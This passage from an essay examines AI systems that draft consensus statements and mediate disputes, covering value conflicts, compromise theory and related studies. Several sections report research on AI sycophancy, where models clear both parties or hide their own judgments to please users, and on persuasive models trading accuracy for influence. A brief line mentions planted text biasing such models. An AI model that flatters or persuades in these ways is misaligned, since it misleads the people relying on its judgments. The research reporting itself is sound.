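Suppose a draft's approval is the sum of its substance, meaning how much of what people want it delivers, and its charm, meaning how pleasantly vague or flattering its wording is. Suppose also that the two vary independently from draft to draft, each on a bell curve. The draft with the highest approval out of 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If substance and charm each have a standard deviation of 1, that draft gains an average of 2.50 points of approval, 1.25 from each. If charm's standard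 deviation is 2 instead, the draft gains an average of 3.95 points, only 0.79 from substance and 3.16 from charm.

Selection still improves substance in both cases, but it improves whatever varies most, and wording is easier to vary than policy. Training a model on people's ratings puts the same kind of pressure on everything it writes. The argument also depends on people submitting honest opinions, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that planted text can bias a model that writes consensus statements.

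Replacing the parties with simulated ones may add to the problem. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes "artificial consensus" among AI agents instructed to hold different values while discussing housing or child welfare. Using a different model for each set of values substantially reduced this consensus.

### Flattery

Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side, and they trusted the flattering model more. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter, even without intending to.

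The most relevant test for a mediator is whether a model tells both sides of a quarrel that they are in the right. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 quarrels from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired each with a version told by the other person. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with colleagues. The model had to judge each version separately, choosing one of two verdicts.

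DeepSeek's model cleared both people in 82.3% of the quarrels when researchers used its API, but in only 43.0% when they used its consumer website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 points higher on the website than through the API. Clearing both people can be the right verdict, since some quarrels have no guilty party. But the researchers used the same quarrels both ways, so something other than the facts of the quarrel was affecting the verdicts.

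Models also seem to make judgments that they don't share with users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent verdicts on an action with what they told the person who had done it. Models that had judged the action wrong often left that out, and their answers became more agreeable or more non-committal.

Vague agreements are a bigger danger when a model interviews the parties one at a time than when it drafts a common text. If the model privately tells both the privacy party and the research party that they are being entirely reasonable, it raises both sides' expectations, and the easiest draft that fits what it told them is a vague one. A model that reads both parties' opinions together can't flatter one as freely at the other's expense. Nobody has yet tested whether flattery during interviews leads to vaguer settlements.

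### Persuasion and accuracy

A machine could also win approval for a poor text by arguing well for it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. In one method, which closely resembles the selection of group statements, they trained a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then sent the best of at least 12. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

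That is a small loss, but other methods led to larger ones. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make facts up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors occurred because the models were making so many claims.

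This counts against part of the argument about vagueness, because making more checkable claims made the models more persuasive. But those claims were about evidence, and a mediator's assistant could offer twenty precise facts about data breaches in support of a settlement that never defines "identifiable".

People are not good at catching the errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Newer models out-persuaded champion debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even after the debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of the persuasion wore off, with the models' effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. If a party's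 approval of a settlement depended on such a conversation, much of that approval might be gone before the first study began.

Newer models may be able to persuade without becoming less accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. This result comes from one model at one time. Accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a list of true facts can still leave out the one that would have made a party refuse.

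### Whether vagueness wins approval

The most direct evidence goes against the idea that vague texts please everyone. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* predicted that ambiguous statements would win broader support. The study had language models play about 30 readers with different viewpoints, scored each statement with the disagreement measure described above, and compared the scores with real people's votes.

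On Polis, they analyzed the debate about Uber in Taiwan and three Austrian discussions of climate policy. They measured each statement's appeal across the divide by its support in whichever of the two opposing groups liked it less. Ambiguous statements did not consistently do better in any of the four discussions. They then analyzed about 70 statements by the Habermas Machine on each of eight questions, using only groups that had begun with people on both sides. As ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed and more agreed slightly or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed.

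The researchers suggest that a vague statement may not reassure either side about what it would mean in practice. If so, many readers treat a gap as a reason for caution, and it is too simple to assume that each party fills the gaps in its own favour.

The researchers had checked their simulated readers against real ones on only 20 university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48. The study is also observational, so the length or extremity of the statements could be affecting the result. Its subjects were members of the public, who lose nothing by giving a low rating. A negotiator who must reach an agreement by a deadline has a much stronger reason to accept a vague one.

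Some students in the Agora study by Ravi and colleagues made their proposals vague to gain predicted support. Even one who could hear people's reasons concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". But the two groups differed little in how specific their proposals were. On a scale from 0 to 3, students who saw only the predicted support averaged 1.57 and those who could also hear reasons averaged 1.68, a difference that could easily be chance. The topic made a much bigger difference. Both groups wrote far more specific proposals about the minimum wage than about whether companies should prefer domestic applicants, a subject most of those interviewed knew less about. Some proposals may therefore be vague because the people writing them don't know what else to propose.

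A designer can ask a model to be specific. The second *Generative Social Choice* paper instructs its model to take "a single, clear stance", avoid listing several viewpoints and include a very high level of detail. That works best for a statement on behalf of people who already agree. When two parties are opposed, a single clear stance might just be the position of one of them.

A compromise is hard to check because readers can mistake a decisive tone for a decision. The ambiguity researchers built a set of 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum, when many people who wanted a republic disagreed about how to choose its president. Half the policies sounded vague but led readers to the same conclusions, and the other half sounded firm but divided them. When asked directly how ambiguous each policy was, a language model ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Working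 through concrete cases with different readers recovered the correct order. The researchers designed the set to make direct questioning fail, so it will usually work better than it did here. In a study of betting contracts that the same paper cites, a language model's clarity scores helped predict which contracts people would later dispute. But even a rule that sounds as firm as "no outsider shall ever read an identifiable record" could leave the parties arguing for years about whether a postcode makes a record identifiable.

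## Disputes that no compromise can settle, or that a machine should not settle

Clearer wording can fix an agreement that is vague because nobody finished writing it, but it can't settle a dispute between two parties whose demands, once clear, can't both be met.

### When two essentials exclude each other

Suppose the privacy party adds a new essential:

- p4: No computation at all runs on a patient's record without that patient's consent.

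The hospital rule, under which hospitals run the researchers' programs and release only totals, now fails. It relied on the difference between "reading" a record and "drawing on" it, and p4 now forbids drawing on it too. The research party's essential is still r1′, that every study draws on the record of every patient who had not withdrawn when it started. Every study must therefore draw on the record of Ann, who never answered the request for consent and has never withdrawn. Either a person must read her record or a machine must compute with it, but p1 forbids outsiders to read it and p4 forbids the computing.

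One gap remains, because a hospital clerk is not an outsider and could add Ann to a tally by hand. A privacy party that objects only to machines might accept this, although clerks could hardly do it for 58 million people. If the party objects to any use without consent, it will consider the hand count a computation too, which leaves no possible arrangement.

Better technology would not help. Some encryption methods let a computer work on a record without decrypting it, but the computer still uses the record. Software can generate artificial records that resemble real ones, but it has to process the real ones first.

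A method that discards every settlement that breaks an essential would now correctly return an empty list. Unlimited weakening and voting rules would hide the lack of an acceptable settlement, because both always produce a settlement. A language model asked for common ground might well hide it too, by writing a paragraph about respecting patients while advancing research.

### Conflicts of logic and conflicts of circumstance

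An empty list can also mean that nobody has thought of the right arrangement yet. Someone who assumed that researchers must read the records they use would have found p1 and r1 just as irreconcilable.

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) offer definitions, intended for robots that must plan with several values at once, that help to tell these cases apart. A problem consists of a set of values, a starting situation and a description of what each available action does. It is a conflict if no plan satisfies all the values. The conflict is *physical* if this is true for every starting situation, and *logical* if it is true for every starting situation and every set of available actions.

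| Conflict | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the present situation only | p4 and r1′, while some patients have not answered | Consent from everyone who has not withdrawn |
| Physical | "Researchers study every record" and "No outsider ever reads a record", when reading is the only way to study one | A new tool, such as a program that returns totals |
| Logical | "A study counts Ann" and "No study ever counts Ann" | A change in what one party demands |

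By these definitions, p4 and r1′ have the shallowest kind of conflict, since it would vanish if everybody consented, but it is hard to remove in practice. In the Swiss hospital study, even if a campaign had persuaded half of the patients who had not given consent, 32% of all patients would still have been missing. A law that treated silence as consent would remove the conflict only formally, by changing what the privacy party meant by "consent".

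New institutions, like new tools, can remove a conflict. Several European countries eased the clash between conscription and pacifists' refusal to bear arms by creating civilian service in places such as hospitals and care homes. A few "total objectors" refused civilian service too, because they objected to conscription itself. p4 resembles their position.

A mediator can use these distinctions to decide where to look for a resolution. Once a theorem prover has found the smallest group of statements that contradict each other, someone can mark each as a demand, a definition, a fact about patients or a fact about technology. In Ann's case, the technological premise is that using a record means either reading it or computing with it. No invention seems likely to change that, so the mediator should stop looking for a better platform and talk to the parties about their demands.

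If the conflict remains, at least one value has to be dropped. Grandi and colleagues consider a robot that drops as few values as possible. If it can't obey both "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", dropping either one leaves it with one value, so the rule can't choose between them. They propose ranking the values, so that lower ones matter only when higher ones leave a tie. This suits a robot with a single ranking, but in the records dispute p4 and r1′ are each at the top of a different party's list, so somebody would have to decide which party comes first.

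### Plural values and parity

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that conflicts between values were a permanent part of human life. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he attacked the old belief that all genuine values must fit together. Liberty, equality, justice and mercy are each worth having for their own sake, but more of one can mean less of another. Berlin later called the idea of a world that contains every good incoherent, which would mean that no invention could bring it about.

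If Berlin was right, a search for a value blend can fail even when both parties are honest and understand each other perfectly. The side that gives way also loses something of real value, and a settlement should admit this. The search may still succeed in a particular case, and Berlin wanted people to balance claims and soften collisions where they could. Values often collide because people push them to the limit, but an essential usually requires less than that. Follett, for example, needed only protection from the north wind, not perfectly still air. p4 and r1′ collide because one covers every patient and the other forbids every use without consent. When a search fails, a mediator should first ask whether the parties really mean words like "every" and "no".

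Ruth Chang, another philosopher, examined a difficulty that arises when several settlements are available. Suppose settlement A lets patients leave a study that is already under way. Settlement B does not, but it sends each patient a quarterly list of the studies that used their record. A patient considers both and finds neither better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to B should make it better than A. Let B+ be B with a monthly list. She prefers B+ to B but still doesn't find it better than A, so A and B were not equally good.

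In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that such options can be *on a par*, or comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible painter. If that painter improved in tiny steps until he matched Michelangelo, no single step seems big enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. John Broome has suggested that the puzzle comes from vagueness in the word "better".

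Whichever explanation is right, a single score can't represent the patient's judgment. If A and B have the same score and B+ scores higher than B, then B+ also scores higher than A, and the program will recommend it. A program could check for such cases by offering small improvements and seeing whether people's choices change. If their choices stay the same, it should return both settlements without ranking them. Chang holds that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and make it their own. A program that ranked one settlement higher by a tenth of a point would make that choice for them, probably without anyone noticing.

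### When the search comes back empty

Some disputes may be unsuitable for consensus tools. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) see no principled middle ground on issues such as abortion, where coherent moral frameworks support opposite answers and people tie their position to their identity. They also criticise chatbots whose designers count a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine.

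The paper's prototype, CONSIDER, gives the user a serious opponent written by a language model. It is meant to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. The paper describes the design and its risks but reports no trial. A value blend need not lie between the two positions, so one may exist even when there is no middle ground. But the lack of a middle ground is a good reason to let a system report that it has found nothing.

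Several designs present disagreements without trying to settle them. Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries of public opinion to show irreconcilable tensions as well as shared ground. For disputes over data centres, *EJAI* (2026) gives two AI personas the same evidence, has the second answer the first, and presents their exchange in a table for the public to judge.

Somebody still has to decide what the hospitals do. Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo (2018), in *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks*, point out that two parties can compromise on the procedure by agreeing in advance to accept a third party's ruling, even if it is one-sided. The privacy and research parties could let a court or a public vote decide on p4. This would not be a value blend, because one of them would lose an essential, and each would have to judge whether it could accept that risk. But it may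 be better than a text worded as if neither had lost.

### Settlements that nobody should make

An agreement can preserve what each party cares about most and still be wrong. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defended many compromises that sacrifice some justice for peace. But he argued that people should never make a *rotten compromise*, one that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime of cruelty and humiliation, whatever they would gain from it.

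One of his cases is the United States Constitution of 1787. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia would not join a union that could immediately ban the import of slaves. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning it before 1808 and required states to return people who had escaped slavery. The southern delegates kept what they called essential, while the northern ones got their union. Both knew broadly what they had given up, so the bargain might well have passed tests of entailment and informed endorsement. The enslaved people were not a party, so those tests would not have covered anything essential to them.

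The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Suppose the hospitals and the researchers agree that studies may use prisoners' records without asking the prisoners. Both get everything they want, and the prisoners have no part in the agreement. Including them would help here, but including the people affected is not always enough. If enslaved people had taken part in 1787 with a veto, their essentials would have contradicted the slaveholders', and the search would have found no settlement. Slavery would have continued under the existing laws of the states that allowed it.

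The program could be given moral constraints, so that it discards unjust settlements before it considers what anyone wants. This is technically easy, but deciding who writes the constraints is hard.

If the parties write the constraints, a party with an unjust demand can refuse any constraint that excludes it. If the designers write them, they decide which demands count according to their moral views. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, notes that the Habermas Machine's designers removed questions likely to elicit "extremist views", without publishing what they meant by "extremist". Such a filter may be sensible in an experiment with volunteers, but in a real dispute it could exclude one side's whole case. Legislators and courts have more authority than a software company, but they can also protect unjust demands, as the law protected those of slaveholders in 1787.

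*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a signed "deliberation constitution", in which facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance how much weight the system may give to aims such as approval and diversity. This makes the choices visible but does little for people without a representative. The least bad option is probably a short public list of constraints that outsiders can challenge, taken mostly from laws that already bind the parties. The list should leave out the matter in dispute, because a designer who listed p4 as a basic right, for example, would decide the dispute against the research party before the search began.

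### Compromise and integrity

Even when a settlement is not rotten, a party may feel that conceding anything would betray its principles. Martin Benjamin answered this worry in *Splitting the Difference* (1990). As Raus and colleagues explain, he tied a person's identity to a fairly stable set of values, to what the person says about them, and to conduct that matches. Benjamin argued that people usually care about more than their position on the disputed question. They may also value respecting reasonable opponents and continuing to work with them, so a concession can fit their values as a whole better than a fight would. He thought this most plausible when the facts are uncertain, the moral question is complex, the parties have to keep cooperating, the decision can't wait and resources are scarce.

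Raus and colleagues consider two hospitals in the same network, in a country where euthanasia is legal. One opposes euthanasia and the other allows it. The first could transfer patients who ask for euthanasia to the second, so that each hospital keeps its own practice and the patients get what they asked for. But the first hospital may still feel complicit, because it agreed to an arrangement that leads to euthanasia. The transfer preserves what this hospital cares about most if its commitment is "we do not perform euthanasia", but not if it is "we do not help anyone obtain euthanasia".

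A machine can show the hospital both wordings, but it can't tell from the hospital's past behaviour which one its integrity requires, especially if the question has never come up. Integrity also doesn't make a settlement just, since a slaveholder could have stable values, state them openly and live by them.

### Whether a machine should write the agreement

Some critics object to machine-written agreements even when the terms are good. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do the blending themselves. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue more fully for a similar view in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They hold that people learn from reasoning with one another, and that this learning makes an agreement valuable and creates the conditions for it to bind them. An agreement that a machine produced without this reasoning would lack that value. They therefore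 distinguish AI that helps people deliberate, by finding consensus among positions they have written, from AI that generates consensus statements and so risks deliberating for them.

A related objection is that aiming at consensus distorts the discussion. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, whom it includes and the kind of rationality it assumes. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine misreads the philosopher it is named after. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but they may legitimately fail to reach it. The machine always ends with a group statement, so it cannot conclude that the positions are irreconcilable. Its users also never answer one another. Habermas also said the researchers had misunderstood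 his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

How much authorship matters depends on what the agreement is for. If a librarian had suggested opening the next window, Follett and the other reader would have lost nothing, because each could check at once that the solution worked. The hospital rule is harder to check, and people who worked it out by arguing are better able to apply it to unforeseen cases than people who approved a machine's draft in fifteen minutes.

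The proposal to let AI only discover agreement would also prevent it from suggesting arrangements that nobody has put forward, and the most useful settlements are often of that kind. Enríquez and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they write approvingly of a system that generates policies that people haven't stated. It might be more workable to let machines propose options but require people to do the reasoning and make the choice.

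### Scale, access and drafts that people amend

Defenders of AI mediation reply that the alternative is often no deliberation at all. Tessler and colleagues cite a new American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates worked it out through public consultation and praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Public meetings favour people who speak confidently and have their evenings free.

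Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could inspect each stage to see where a concern disappeared. The plan still needs testing, and all 100 table statements could leave out a concern that two people hold at every table.

AI can also help more people take part through translation and simpler language, but it may discourage some from joining. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were responding to descriptions and had not seen such a system's writing. Still, a process that sceptics avoid will underrepresent them, even if it treats its participants fairly.

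The best reply to the objection about authorship is to treat the machine's text as a draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the Habermas Machine's statements before a group sees them, and they describe the statements as proposals that people may reject. They add that a statement could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which partly answers Palomo Hernández. But a system that selects statements by predicted approval will produce one like this only if people rate such statements highly.

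*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that each draft include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. People could veto the result, and participants could challenge individual clauses. Each participant would get three challenges per round, with more for members of underrepresented groups. The paper suggests the formula 3 + 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of representation, so someone from a group with a 10% share would get 4.8 challenges, or about five.

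Amending a draft is easier than writing one, but a group that starts from a machine's draft may argue about its clauses and never consider a different arrangement. Enríquez and colleagues therefore advise offering several options instead of a single recommendation. A mediator could also ask the parties to sketch their own solutions before showing them the machine's.

### When a machine speaks for the minority

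A machine that restates people's views might be most useful to those who are afraid to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group used a text chat to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

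Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own arguments against the majority. In the other half, it did this and also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be speaking for the junior. Afterwards, the juniors gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

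| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI argues for itself | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised with it than with no AI. They typed about 23% more than without AI, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither design gave them much influence, and about 80% of decisions favoured the seniors.

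The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for an opinion and felt intimidated when it did not. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a short paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee argue that the juniors became invisible because the relay hid who was speaking and the seniors discounted the message because it came from a machine. Some juniors also disliked how the AI reworded their ideas, and one complained that it had made an idea sound too formal. The AI spoke only once every eight turns, so a relayed point could arrive too late.

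Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers had also assigned them their opinions, and someone defending a real commitment might react more strongly, or might be glad of any way to express it. The Habermas Machine's users had a better experience, in that they usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But they were strangers of equal standing, and they all knew the machine was working from their own opinions.

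Disputes over records often involve people of unequal standing, such as a nurse who objects to a plan that hospital managers support. The managers may ignore the objection if an AI posts it as its own. If the AI says a staff member raised it, they may take it more seriously, but in a small department they may also guess who it was. The nurse should see the exact wording first and decide whether to send it and whether to be named.
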